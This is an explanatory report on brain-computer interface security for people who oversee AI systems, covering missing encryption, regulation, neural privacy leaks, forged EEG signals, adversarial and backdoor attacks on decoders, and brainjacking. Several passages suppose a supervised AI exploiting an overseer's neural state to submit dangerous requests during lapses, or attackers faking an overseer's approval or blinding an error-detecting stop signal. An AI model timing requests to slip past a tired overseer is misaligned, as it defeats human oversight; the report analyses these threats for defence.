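Schroder and colleagues class two risks of brain-computer interfaces as shared with other devices. One is the theft, corruption or loss of data. The other is physiological takeover, in which a remote command makes a device perform an unwanted action. They note that an attacker could make an insulin pump deliver a lethal overdose or stop a pacemaker from stimulating the heart. Researchers demonstrated remote attacks on an insulin pump in 2011.

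Other medical devices can also be disabled, but some researchers argue that most of them sit outside the body or are easy to reset, whereas a BCI that stops working or needs a reset may require surgery.

They class the other four as unique to BCIs: unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, images added to or removed from vision, and words added to or left out of speech. They judge that AI increases the risk of all seven.

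Schroder and colleagues are not entirely consistent in their sorting, because a separate table labels malicious software updates as unique to BCIs, although they also cite a 2018 news report about malware placed directly on a pacemaker. Still, the four unique consequences include the ones that matter most for oversight. An attacker who altered the output of a speech implant could make an overseer appear to approve a plan, and the overseer's colleagues might not suspect anything, whereas they would know that something had gone wrong if the attacker killed the overseer by hacking an insulin pump.

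### Seven of eight designs without encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Schroder and colleagues reproduce a 2020 survey of eight BCI designs, seven of which had no encryption. The engineers who ran the survey had built the eighth, a low-power implant processor called HALO.

Schroder and colleagues describe the seven as leading products on the market, which is too strong. Medtronic and NeuroPace do sell brain stimulators, but several other entries are research designs, listed in the table by a researcher's surname. In *HALO*, the system's engineers, Karageorgos, Sriram and colleagues, call a later version of the list "commercial and research BCIs". The Neuralink entry has 3,072 recording channels, three times the number of electrodes in the N1, so it describes an earlier design than the one patients have now.

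In that later paper, from 2023, Karageorgos and colleagues wrote that "No existing BCI supports encryption". They were presenting a processor that includes encryption among its features. Their claim may have been true, but their table of only seven designs, including HALO, cannot establish it.

The usual reason for leaving encryption out is power. An implant must not heat brain tissue by more than 1 °C, so manufacturers generally aim to keep its consumption below 15 milliwatts. By its designers' estimate, HALO's encryption module needs 0.11 milliwatts:

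0.11 / 15 ≈ 0.7 percent of the budget

The radio and the rest of the processor use more power, but they would need it anyway. If the estimate is right, power use alone is a weak justification.

These tables don't show whether the N1 or the Stentrode encrypts its wireless signals today. The evidence on consumer headsets is more recent. *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Tarkhani, Qendro and colleagues, 2022) reported more than 300 vulnerabilities in products from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI. *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, September 2026) still listed unencrypted radio links among the weaknesses of BCI systems, along with a lack of authentication, which is the check that a person or device is who it claims to be.

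According to Bagley and colleagues, recent versions of Bluetooth use little enough power for a small head-mounted or implanted device to encrypt continuously and change its keys often. They think the problem is that manufacturers apply such tools unevenly. They also want encryption that a future quantum computer could not break, because someone could copy encrypted brain data now and decrypt it years later. A person whose brain data is stolen cannot change their brain the way they would change a password.

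### Whether anyone has attacked a BCI user

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack on a BCI user outside a research study. The maps of where a BCI can be attacked are based on laboratory experiments, reasoning about how the devices work, and analogies with other technology. Schroder and colleagues write that the concerns "are not purely theoretical", but their evidence consists of experiments, the example of the insulin pump, and criminal attacks on the healthcare sector. The supply-chain cases that Bagley and colleagues describe involve network equipment and contactless access cards. López Bernal and colleagues state that using a stimulator to recreate a neurological disease was only a theoretical possibility when they wrote.

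The analogies are strong for the outer parts of the system but much weaker for the brain. Criminals already attack the kinds of phones and servers that handle brain data, and Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks in the first nine months of 2025. Doctors know what too much insulin does to the body, but Bagley and colleagues stress how little neuroscientists know about how brain activity corresponds to thought. An attacker would face less of this uncertainty in causing a crude effect, such as a seizure, than in producing a particular decision.

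The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that the devices are secure. Criminals have had few implant users to target and little to gain from them. Tu found that studies of implanted BCIs involve small groups of patients, some of whom appear in more than one study, and that long-term monitoring is incomplete. Tu's review reports medical and technical problems, such as wound complications and changes in the device. A clinic looking for such problems might well record a deliberate disruption as a malfunction.

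A threat model that considers only outsiders misses what a device's manufacturer can do with brain data. Bradbury (2026) writes in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* that Interaxon, which makes the Muse headband, reportedly trained AI on its users' brainwave recordings after removing identifying details. The company revised its privacy policy after journalists asked questions. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* puts the amount of data at tens of millions of hours. Encrypting the wireless link would have made no difference, because the company was the intended recipient. An overseer whose BCI came from an AI company would have to consider this risk.

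### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA puts implanted BCIs in Class III, its highest risk class for medical devices, which also includes pacemakers. According to Schroder and colleagues, the FDA issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, but manufacturers were free to ignore it until legislation in 2022 gave the agency power to enforce its requirements. A company that applies to sell a new device must now explain how it will handle security flaws that emerge after the sale and how it will inform affected patients. It must also describe the device's security design and supply a software bill of materials, which lists every software component in the device.

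These duties apply to new applications. Medical devices of this class stay in use for 10 to 30 years, so some that reached the market without basic protections will be around for a long time. Schroder and colleagues also think regulators control implant hardware tightly but software loosely. They write that most regulators ask for "best effort" security without giving examples of a strong login system.

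The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 likewise puts medical BCIs in its highest class, with premarket requirements similar to the American ones. But it puts devices that only monitor the body, and cannot stimulate the brain or otherwise influence its activity, in the lower Class II. That makes sense for the risk of physical injury but less sense for the other risks, since someone could still steal the recordings of a speech implant that never stimulates the brain, or change the words it produces.

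Medical device rules in the US and the EU both depend on a product's medical purpose. American law defines a medical device partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the EU regulation has its own list of medical purposes. A company that sells a recording headset for games or meditation may claim none of them. The headset then comes under general product safety law in the EU and may avoid the FDA's cybersecurity requirements in the US. A healthy person overseeing an AI could therefore end up with a device that had received less security review than a paralysed patient's implant.

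Consumer headsets also have the most documented flaws, but this doesn't prove that they are less secure than implants. López Bernal and colleagues note that researchers have studied scalp recording more than other methods because the equipment is widely available outside clinics. Few security researchers have a brain implant they can test.

### Recommended protections

Schroder and colleagues recommend protections for manufacturers to build and regulators to require. The first concerns software updates, which patients should receive without surgery. The device should check at download, transfer and installation that nobody has altered the update. If an update fails, the implant should return to the last version that worked. Manufacturers should also say how long they will support each version.

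Schroder and colleagues propose separate device logins for viewing data and for changing settings, so that a stolen viewing login cannot alter the stimulation. They also propose that patients be able to reset or block any login. This design also limits what patients can do to their own devices. Schroder and colleagues expect interest in using BCIs to push people beyond normal abilities, and they count preventing such unapproved use among the benefits of good security, though supporters of cognitive augmentation would presumably see it as a drawback.

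They would require encryption for data travelling to or from the implant, but leave it optional for data stored inside the skull if the device has no physical port. They would also let patients switch the wireless connection off and remove devices they no longer trust. Here they assume that a BCI needs a connection only at intervals, to transfer data or update settings. That may be true of an implant that controls seizures, but one that an overseer relies on to intervene at any moment has to stay connected.

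The last set of protections deals with adversarial inputs, which are signals that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model misread them. Manufacturers should train decoders to withstand these signals, and regulators should ask for proof that they have. The device should also monitor the user's cognitive state. When it detects an adversarial input, it should stop acting and prompt the user for instructions.

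Many of these measures are standard practice in other computer systems, and manufacturers could adopt them now. But Bagley and colleagues describe defences designed specifically for BCIs as research prototypes, and they know of no ratified standard for brain data comparable to the one that protects web traffic. Some defences also enlarge the attack surface. A manufacturer that can remotely wipe and reinstall an implant's software can rescue a user from ransomware, but an attacker who gained the same ability could use it too. Bagley and colleagues also warn that a careless system for monitoring a user's cognitive state could violate the user's mental privacy and become another target for attackers, and they know of no well-validated method for detecting abnormal cognition.

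## What neural signals reveal to outsiders

If outsiders obtain a BCI's recordings, the harm depends on what the recordings reveal. The phrase "mind reading" covers three abilities: identifying the person recorded, inferring their state (such as whether they are concentrating or recognise a face), and decoding content, such as the words they are silently saying. At present, headset recordings can be used to identify the wearer far more reliably than to decode any words they are thinking.

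### Guessing a birth month

Research on this threat began with the brain's response to recognition. When people see something that matters to them, such as their own name in a list, the voltage at the scalp rises briefly about 300 milliseconds later. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a malicious app could exploit this response. Twenty-eight computer science students wore a consumer gaming headset while digits, words or pictures flashed on a screen, and software guessed from the headset's recordings which item had mattered to each student.

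Its first guess at the month of birth was right for almost 60 percent of the students, against about 8 percent by chance. For the first digit of a PIN it was right in 20 percent of cases, against 10 percent by chance. The team also expressed the leak as a loss of uncertainty, measured in bits. Twelve equally likely months carry log₂(12) ≈ 3.6 bits, and the best classifier removed 43 percent of that:

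3.6 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 2.0 bits

That leaves the attacker about as uncertain as someone choosing among four months.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The students were asked for their birth month on screen just before the months appeared. They had memorised a random PIN for the experiment and knew they would have to enter its first digit at the end. An early attempt to learn which bank they used by showing them logos failed because they recognised every logo.

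In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information*, Frank, Hwu and colleagues (2013) recorded volunteers' brain activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) during a film in which faces appeared too briefly for most viewers to notice. Software correctly guessed the familiar face for 18 of 27 volunteers, which reduced the attacker's uncertainty by 20.8 percent compared with random guessing. But the team used laboratory equipment instead of a gaming headset, and the contrast was easy because the familiar face was Barack Obama's and the other was a blur.

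In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018), eight people supplied the PIN they used most often. Each then saw it among five random codes, so a blind guess would be right one time in six. The team concluded that an attacker could very probably learn something about a PIN, but that recovering a whole one would be hard. A bank card has 10,000 possible codes, and any other number the person finds familiar can cause a false alarm.

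All of these experiments detected familiarity. The right answer had to be among the items on the screen, and the person had to be looking. An attacker could not use the method to search someone's memory for a secret that nothing on the screen brought to mind.

### Brain recordings as fingerprints

People can be identified without such prompting, because each person's brain activity has stable features that show up whatever they are doing. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, used two public collections of EEG from people imagining movements, one with 9 people and the other with 54, all recorded in two sessions. Software learned to recognize each person from the first session, then had to identify who had produced each short recording in the second. The best of five methods was right 90.8 percent of the time in both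 collections, compared with 11.1 percent by chance for the group of 9 and 1.85 percent for the group of 54.

An attacker with a whole session of recordings can do even better. When Muhaimin and Nagarajan pooled fifty recordings from the same person, one method's accuracy rose from 88.3 to 100 percent in the smaller group.

These results depend on the attacker already having a labelled recording of the same person to match against the anonymous one. Identification can also be less accurate in larger groups. One of the five methods scored 87.0 percent on 9 people from the larger collection but only 66.1 percent on all 54, and a headset company may have many thousands of customers. Still, removing names from recordings, as Interaxon reportedly did before training AI on its users' brainwaves, does not make them anonymous to someone who has another, labelled recording of the same user.

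The features that identify a person can also reveal facts about them. *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers inferred sex, age, diagnosis and use of neurological drugs from EEG templates, the stored patterns that an identification system uses to recognise people. The templates came from 60 healthy people and neurological patients, and the inferences were 70 to 86 percent accurate. Random guessing would be right about half the time on a two-way question such as sex, so the inferences were better than chance but still unreliable.

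### Working, rested or stressed

Identity also gets in the way of measuring mental states. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, tested three large pretrained EEG models and several simpler methods on people whose recordings the software had not seen in training. The best result on each task was:

| What the software had to tell apart | People | Best accuracy | Chance |
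|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | 85% | 50% |
| Alzheimer's disease or good health | 65 | 81% | 50% |
| 24 hours without sleep or normal rest | 36 | 56% | 50% |
| Higher or lower chronic stress | 17 | 55% | 50% |

An earlier evaluation had reported about 90 percent accuracy on the same stress data, but recordings from the same people appeared in both its training and test data. Since 14 of the 17 volunteers had the same stress label in all their recordings, software that recognised the person could give the right label without detecting stress. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training data, accuracy fell to roughly chance. They also found that mathematically removing the identity information from the pretrained models improved their detection of mental arithmetic by 6 to 12 percentage points.

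High accuracy on the people a device was trained on is therefore weak evidence that it can read a stranger's state. A detector trained on one person in many different states might still work on that person, and would be a more realistic threat to someone who wears the same device every day.

### Inner speech

The strongest evidence on the content of thought comes from implants. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with electrodes in the motor cortex who had lost all or most of their intelligible speech to ALS or a stroke. In a test with seven words, a decoder correctly identified 72.6 percent of the words one participant imagined saying and 97.9 percent of those she tried to say aloud. Chance was 14.3 percent. Inner speech produced much the same neural pattern as attempted speech, but weaker.

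The team then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. With a 50-word vocabulary, three participants had error rates of 14, 24 and 33 percent. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, two participants had rates between 26 and 54 percent. A random pick from 125,000 words would almost never be right, but the decoder also used a language model that favours likely word sequences.

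In those tests, participants imagined sentences on request. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether a decoder could pick up private inner speech, using tasks that encourage people to talk to themselves silently. One participant memorised a row of three arrows, perhaps by silently repeating "up, right, up". Decoders choosing between two rows that differed in one arrow did better than chance (50 percent) at every position. They did no better than chance when she saw a single arrow or memorised a drawing of lines, which call for less verbal rehearsal. A second participant showed a weaker effect. While two participants counted shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on.

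Open-ended thought was much harder to decode. When the team asked participants to think of something like a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. It never produced a complete, intelligible sentence from anyone's free thought. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a later review, concludes that reliable, unconstrained communication by imagined speech has not yet been established. A spy would also have trouble telling accurate output from inaccurate output, because a language model can turn weak evidence into a fluent sentence. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) cautions against treating fluent output as unrestricted access to thought.

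### A password for the decoder

Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards against decoding words that the user wants to keep private. The first is for implants that decode attempted speech. The team trained a decoder on attempted and imagined sentences, with the imagined ones labelled as silence. The decoder learned to ignore inner speech and was no worse at decoding attempted speech. This worked on stored recordings, but the team had not yet tried it in live use.

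The second is for implants that decode inner speech on purpose. The decoder stays locked until the user silently says a keyword. In live tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword's presence or absence 98.75 percent of the time. Because there were few trials, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 93 percent.

Both safeguards control what the decoder outputs, so they protect a user from accidentally voicing a private thought, but they do not remove inner speech from the underlying recording. Someone who obtained the raw data could analyse it with a decoder that had no password lock. Kunz and colleagues found that even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode inner speech better than chance.

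### Words from outside the skull

Headsets are much further from decoding inner speech. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora Under a Fixed Architecture* (Suva, Sajin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to three public datasets. With four possible commands and ten people, the method was right 39.5 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. With eight possible words, it was right 20.6 percent of the time in a group of four people and 25.5 percent in a group of three, against 12.5 percent by chance. The decoders got most words wrong even though each was trained on the same person it was tested on.

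Ten quite different decoders all fell within the same narrow range. Suva and colleagues take this as a sign that signal quality and dataset size matter more than decoder design.

More data seems to help, at least with reading. In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) recorded one person's EEG for about 49 hours while some 240,000 words of fiction appeared on a screen, one at a time. Their software then ranked candidate words by how well they matched each recording. The correct word was among the top ten more often than chance, and the score rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, with no sign of levelling off. Conduit reports the same pattern for its own recordings.

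Unlike a word on a screen, however, a private thought produces no visual response and doesn't occur at a known moment. When the team excluded the electrodes over the areas most involved in vision, the word-level gain fell by about a third. Marquardt and colleagues also describe a circular problem. To train a decoder for someone's inner monologue, engineers need recordings matched to what the person was thinking at each moment, but they could only get that information from a working decoder. They cite a 2025 experiment in which software could distinguish five words that a person was reading but did essentially no better than chance on imagined words.

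### What a later decoder could find

A stored recording can reveal more as analysis software improves. Bagley and colleagues describe a threat in which an attacker collects brain recordings now and waits for better decoders. This threat differs from breaking encryption, since the attacker may already have readable data but lack the means to interpret it. As evidence, they cite a study that decoded more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. Newer methods have also identified people from supposedly anonymous chest X-rays and heart recordings.

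A better decoder can extract only information that the electrodes captured. If Suva and colleagues are right about the signal, an old recording from a few scalp electrodes may never yield much inner speech. Implant recordings are a greater concern because they already contain decodable words. Long storage also lets data accumulate. An overseer who wore a headset for eight hours a day would record more than Marquardt's 49 hours by the second week. Those hours would be less useful to an attacker without a record of what the person was reading or doing.

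Bagley and colleagues conclude that companies should base how long they keep recordings on what decoders may be able to do by the end of the storage period, and should err towards overestimating progress. A company planning to keep a recording for ten years should consider what software could extract from it in 2036. Deleting the recording later would not retrieve any copy that had already leaked.

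### A tired or doubtful overseer

Neural signals that reveal an overseer's mental state may pose a greater security risk than those that reveal the content of their thoughts. An outsider or the supervised AI could use them to submit a dangerous request when the overseer is tired or inattentive.

Lin's results suggest that software can often tell from a stranger's EEG whether the person is doing mental arithmetic or resting, but can barely tell whether they have missed a night's sleep. The arithmetic result does not show that software could tell careful review from careless review. Martinovic and colleagues mention earlier research that used EEG to estimate drowsiness in drivers and mental workload in air-traffic controllers. Both jobs somewhat resemble oversight. These findings need not conflict with Lin's, because being drowsy at a particular moment is different from having missed a night's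 sleep.

None of the experiments described here tested whether software could detect that a person reviewing a plan had misgivings about it or had spotted an error. On this evidence, it is an assumption that an AI could read an overseer's doubts from a headset.

Even an unreliable detector could be useful to someone patient. Suppose an overseer's attention lapses 5 percent of the time, and a detector is right 85 percent of the time in both directions. These figures are only an illustration. In 2,000 short periods there would be 100 lapses, of which the detector would flag 85, and 1,900 attentive periods, of which it would wrongly flag 285. The chance that a flagged period was a real lapse would be

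85 / (85 + 285) ≈ 23 percent

Most of the detector's alarms would be false, but an attacker who waited for an alarm would be more than four times as likely to catch a lapse as one who picked a moment at random.

Two of the usual limits on laboratory studies would also be weaker here. Volunteers in those studies cooperated and often spent time calibrating the software, which a victim of spying would have no reason to do. But an overseer would willingly calibrate the device, because it works badly otherwise, and would wear it every day. The third limit would remain, because people at work talk, move and switch tasks, and muscle activity disturbs EEG.

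A supervised AI may not need brain data to tell when its overseer is tired or inattentive. It can already see the time of day, how long the overseer takes to answer and how many plans in a row the overseer has approved without comment. A BCI adds risk only if the neural signal reveals more than these clues do, and the experiments above did not measure that. Neural readings could also help with oversight, for example if they were used to prompt a tired overseer to hand over to a colleague, but the organisation would have to keep them away from the supervised AI.

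### Hiding the signal and what it costs

The simplest defence is to collect and share less. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, recommends collecting and storing as little data as possible and letting users change their permissions over time. A user might allow the decoding of attempted speech but not inner speech, or refuse cloud processing of recordings. Deleting recordings has drawbacks, because engineers can use old ones to improve a decoder, and an organisation might need them to investigate an approval that an overseer denies having given.

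Processing neural signals on the device keeps the raw recording away from outside servers. Schroder and colleagues note that storage on an implant is faster to access but more expensive than remote storage, which can hold more. Local processing does not protect data that the device sends out. *NeuroPriv* (2026) examines a wearable system that keeps its raw EEG and releases just 17 numbers for each stretch of recording. The paper treats even these numbers as a possible leak, because a pattern specific to one person could let different services track that person without knowing their name.

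Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, found a related leak in three AI models that turn EEG into lists of numbers for other software. An attacker with only these numbers could partly reconstruct the strength of the brain's rhythms at different frequencies, even for people who weren't in the attacker's training data. Adding random noise made people harder to identify but left this leak in place. So did differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a trained model, at the settings that kept the software useful. Tai does not claim that an attacker could rebuild the original recording or diagnose an illness from these numbers.

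Masking changes a recording to hide some of what it contains. Muhaimin and Nagarajan altered the statistical features that distinguish one person's EEG from another's, while trying to preserve the signals of imagined movements. The accuracy of the best of their five identification methods then fell from 90.8 to 15.6 percent in the group of 9 and to 9.9 percent in the group of 54. Movement decoding also became less accurate, by 7.0 percentage points in the smaller group and 2.1 in the larger. A 7-point loss would cause noticeably more mistakes for someone steering a cursor.

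The mask was much less effective against software that used other features of the signal. One such program still identified people in the smaller group 83.3 percent of the time, down from 94.4 percent. An older mask by another team had the opposite weakness. It cut that kind of identification to 8.5 percent in Muhaimin and Nagarajan's tests but barely affected their own five methods. It is not yet known whether one recording can have both protections and remain useful.

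## Altered commands, altered decoders and unwanted stimulation

Masking alters a recording to protect the person it came from, but an attacker could alter one to make that person appear to want something else. This would violate integrity, the goal of keeping data and commands unaltered. With a BCI, keeping the data unaltered is not enough. If an attacker feeds false signals to the electrodes, the device may store and send them without altering them. An attacker who changes the decoder can make it turn an accurate recording into the wrong command. If an attacker uses a stimulator to change the brain's activity, every later step may still work as designed.

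An overseer therefore needs a stricter kind of integrity, in which the command that arrives is the one the person meant and the device acts on the brain only in ways the person has agreed to. Researchers have forged signals on real EEG equipment and taken control of a real brain stimulator. However, the attacks on decoders described below used stored recordings. Most claims about what a hijacked stimulator could do to a person are inferences.

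### False brain signals

In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma (2023) used radio interference to insert false brain waves remotely into three EEG devices: a research device, an open-source one and a consumer headset. They made a virtual keyboard type any character they chose, crashed a drone and made a meditation program report false meditative states. Earlier attacks had needed access to at least the EEG data stream. According to Bagley and colleagues, a strong enough false signal can completely override the user's own.

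Users would notice some of these failures more easily than others. A crash is obvious, and a wrong letter appears on the screen, but someone who is told that they are in a meditative state has little to check that reading against. A device that monitored an overseer's alertness would have the same problem, because a false "alert" reading would look just like a real one.

Encryption would not stop this kind of attack, since the device would encrypt the false signal too. Defences have to work at or near the electrodes, and Bagley and colleagues find weaknesses in each option. Heavy shielding is impractical in a device worn on the head. Filters cannot reliably remove interference that resembles brain activity. Software that looks for statistical traces of interference exists for other sensors, but nobody has yet adapted it to BCI hardware.

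Armengol-Urpi and colleagues attacked only EEG devices. The skull gives implants some protection, but Bagley and colleagues advise designers to assume that someone will eventually find a way to attack implants too.

They also warn of replay, in which an attacker plays back a genuine recording of the user's earlier brain activity. A device can guard against this by checking that a signal is live and belongs to the current session, but many devices on the market do not. The warning is so far based on how BCIs work. The forgery experiment that Bagley and colleagues cite fooled systems that identify people by their heartbeat.

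### Small changes that mislead a decoder

An attacker who can reach the digital signal may need to change it only slightly, because an adversarial input can look almost identical to the original.

Some arithmetic shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose a very simple decoder adds up 10,000 measurements, giving each the same weight. If random noise nudges every measurement up or down by one unit, most of the nudges cancel out, and the total typically shifts by about

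√10,000 = 100 units

If an attacker chooses every nudge to push the total the same way, the total shifts by 10,000 units, a hundred times as much. Real decoders are more complicated, but the principle is similar, so it may still be easy for an attacker to cause errors in a decoder that works well under ordinary noise.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested this on recordings of nine people who each imagined four kinds of movement. Small changes cut the accuracy of EEGNet, a widely used decoder, from 57 to 23 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A second decoder's accuracy fell less, from 58 to 42 percent.

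They mainly wanted to know whether compressing a decoder to fit a low-power device makes it safer, and found that it did not. When they removed half of EEGNet's connections or stored its numbers less precisely, its accuracy under attack stayed between 22 and 24 percent. Changes designed to fool the full-size decoder also worked almost as well on the compressed ones, so an attacker would not need to know which version a device was running. They made all these changes in software and did not test physical attacks.

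*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, 2026) assumed an attacker who knows much less. A company can build a private decoder on top of a public EEG model. The attacker had the public model and a small set of labelled recordings from the same kind of task, but could not inspect or query the private decoder. The tasks were recognising imagined movements, emotions and seizures. Across 36 combinations of task, model and training method, the attack reduced the private decoders' accuracy by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In most of these combinations, random noise made almost no difference.

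Keeping a decoder secret is therefore a weak defence if it was built on a public model, and a flaw in one such model could affect many companies' products at once. More thorough retraining helps. Decoders whose makers retrained the whole public model lost 14.0 points on average, compared with 31.8 for those whose makers trained only a final layer.

Both of these 2026 studies tested only attacks meant to make the decoder wrong. Forcing a particular command is harder, but Bagley and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which tiny changes to EEG made two kinds of speller output any character the attacker chose.

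### Training decoders to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training. Engineers alter the training signals as an attacker would, and train the decoder to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the decoder's settings, x for a recording and δ for a small change to it, they look for the θ that minimises

average over recordings of [ the largest error(θ, x + δ) that any allowed δ can cause ]

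The part in brackets finds the most harmful small change to each recording, and the engineers then adjust the decoder to withstand it.

Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, combined adversarial training with two other measures. They disturbed the decoder's own settings during training, so that it would depend less on their exact values, and they made it adjust to the statistics of each new user's signals. They tested the result on five datasets, always on people whose recordings the decoder had not seen. These are the average results on two of the datasets, against attackers who knew everything about the decoder:

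| Task | Decoder | No attack | Under attack | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling apart six imagined movements | Undefended | 36% | 10% | 17% |
| Telling apart six imagined movements | With SAFE | 42% | 28% | 17% |
| Detecting the brain's response to a target item | Undefended | 77% | 67% | 50% |
| Detecting the brain's response to a target item | With SAFE | 82% | 75% | 50% |

This is a real improvement, and it did not reduce ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training alone cut accuracy on unaltered movement recordings from 36 to 26 percent, but the adjustment to each user more than made up for the loss. Under attack, the defended decoder still misread 72 percent of the imagined movements.

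Against attackers who could only query the decoder and observe its answers, SAFE lost at most about one percentage point on these two tasks. Jia and colleagues consider this the more realistic case, since attackers seldom have full access to a model. But they did not test backdoors or the kind of attack Cong and colleagues later tested, which starts from a public model.

*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (Chowdhury and Hossain, 2026) reports much higher figures, which are hard to accept. Its small neural network was right 88 percent of the time on unaltered signals and 73 percent under attack. That fall is more believable than the average of 99.97 percent reported under attack after the network was made more robust. A defended decoder should not normally do better under attack than the original does on unaltered signals. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results may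 look unusually strong, and attribute them partly to averaging the outputs of ten networks. Each network was trained on nine-tenths of the data, so if the final test reused any of that data, most of the networks would already have seen the right answers. The paper reports results for only one simple attack.

### Backdoors

An attacker who can influence a decoder's training can plant a backdoor and activate it later by adding a trigger to the signal. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with three public EEG datasets by adding a small number of altered recordings to the training data. At its most effective, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer about 99 percent of the time. The least vulnerable decoder, an older statistical method for recognising imagined movements, gave that answer at most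 38 percent of the time. Accuracy on signals without the trigger usually changed by less than five percentage points.

One of the datasets came from people using a speller that sometimes chose the wrong letter. When people notice a machine make a mistake, their EEG briefly changes, and an overseer's BCI could in principle detect this change and use it as an early stop signal. With the trigger present, one backdoored decoder classified 98.7 percent of the responses to errors as "good feedback". Even without the trigger, the decoders in this test were right only about 65 percent of the time, so they would have made an unreliable alarm.

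In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) altered the processing a signal goes through before it reaches the decoder. This reduced the accuracy of both neural networks and older statistical decoders to roughly chance on three datasets. When they used the altered processing to trigger a backdoor, the attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time in most cases. The changes were barely visible in the signals, in plots of their frequencies or in maps of activity across the scalp, so an engineer who looked at the recordings would probably see nothing wrong.

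Both backdoor studies used stored recordings and assumed the attacker could get altered examples into the training data. That assumption is plausible because labelled brain recordings are expensive to collect, and many developers rely on public datasets and ready-made models. Bagley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in a dataset meant for public release. The backdoor took effect only when a developer adapted a model trained on that dataset to a new user.

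Digital signatures protect part of this chain by letting a device check that an update comes from the manufacturer and that nobody has altered it. In remote attestation, a related check, a phone or computer verifies a BCI's identity and the state of its software before accepting its data. Bagley and colleagues note that commercial wearable BCIs often lack such protections, although the techniques are well established.

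If poisoned recordings had already put a backdoor in the decoder, the manufacturer could sign it without knowing. Bagley and colleagues therefore also recommend tracking where each recording came from, checking that nobody has altered it and auditing datasets before training begins. Training on users' own devices, as SAFE does, keeps the raw recordings private but makes such audits harder. A malicious participant could send a harmful update to the shared decoder, and it might look like ordinary variation between brains.

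### Sabotage that looks like drift

Engineers could mistake sabotage for the normal drift in brain signals. Changes in how the electrode touches the skin add to that drift, and so does the brain's adaptation as a person learns to use the device.

Decoder accuracy also varies so much between people that a low score from a new user gives an engineer little reason to suspect sabotage. On a four-movement task, SAFE's accuracy ranged from 31 to 73 percent across nine people, without any attack.

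Engineers normally correct drift by recalibrating the decoder on fresh recordings, but this can make tampering worse. If an attacker has been altering those recordings, recalibration trains the decoder to treat the altered signals as normal. If the attacker works slowly enough, recalibration could cause much of the damage. Bagley and colleagues infer this danger from how the devices work and cite no case of such an attack on a BCI.

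A backdoor is even harder to detect because it can leave everyday accuracy unchanged. Engineers can test a decoder on old recordings, which do not drift, but this would reveal a backdoor only if the recordings contained its trigger.

### Brainjacking

Brainjacking means taking control of a brain implant without authorisation. Laurie Pycroft and colleagues used the term in the title of a 2016 paper on the security of implants that stimulate the nervous system. López Bernal and colleagues and Bagley and colleagues both cite that paper. The concern began with deep brain stimulators, which send electrical pulses through fine wires to particular areas of the brain. Doctors cannot physically reach the implanted device, so they communicate with it wirelessly, which gives attackers a possible way in.

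Elektor's *Scientists hack medical brain-computer interface* (2018) reports that Belgian scientists took control of a neurostimulator and proposed ways to make such implants more secure. The article warns that an attacker could use the method to cause serious, even fatal, brain damage, but this is a prediction; the scientists demonstrated only control of the device.

Some predictions of this kind rest on well-understood biology. In a seizure, large groups of neurons fire in step. During a long seizure, they use up energy and oxygen faster than the body can replace them, which can injure or kill brain tissue. Bagley and colleagues reason that a stimulator able to produce such synchronised activity could cause a seizure. They also point out that this harm could occur without an attacker, for example if a doctor prescribed a drug that makes seizures more likely without knowing that the patient's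 stimulator needed adjusting.

### What a simulated brain can show

Nobody can ethically test harmful stimulation on people, so some researchers have turned to simulations. López Bernal and colleagues, in *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, modelled 276 neurons from a mouse's visual cortex and simulated eight kinds of attack on them, based on familiar attacks against computer networks. Some of the simulated attacks forced neurons to fire, some silenced them, and others did both or copied one group's activity onto another.

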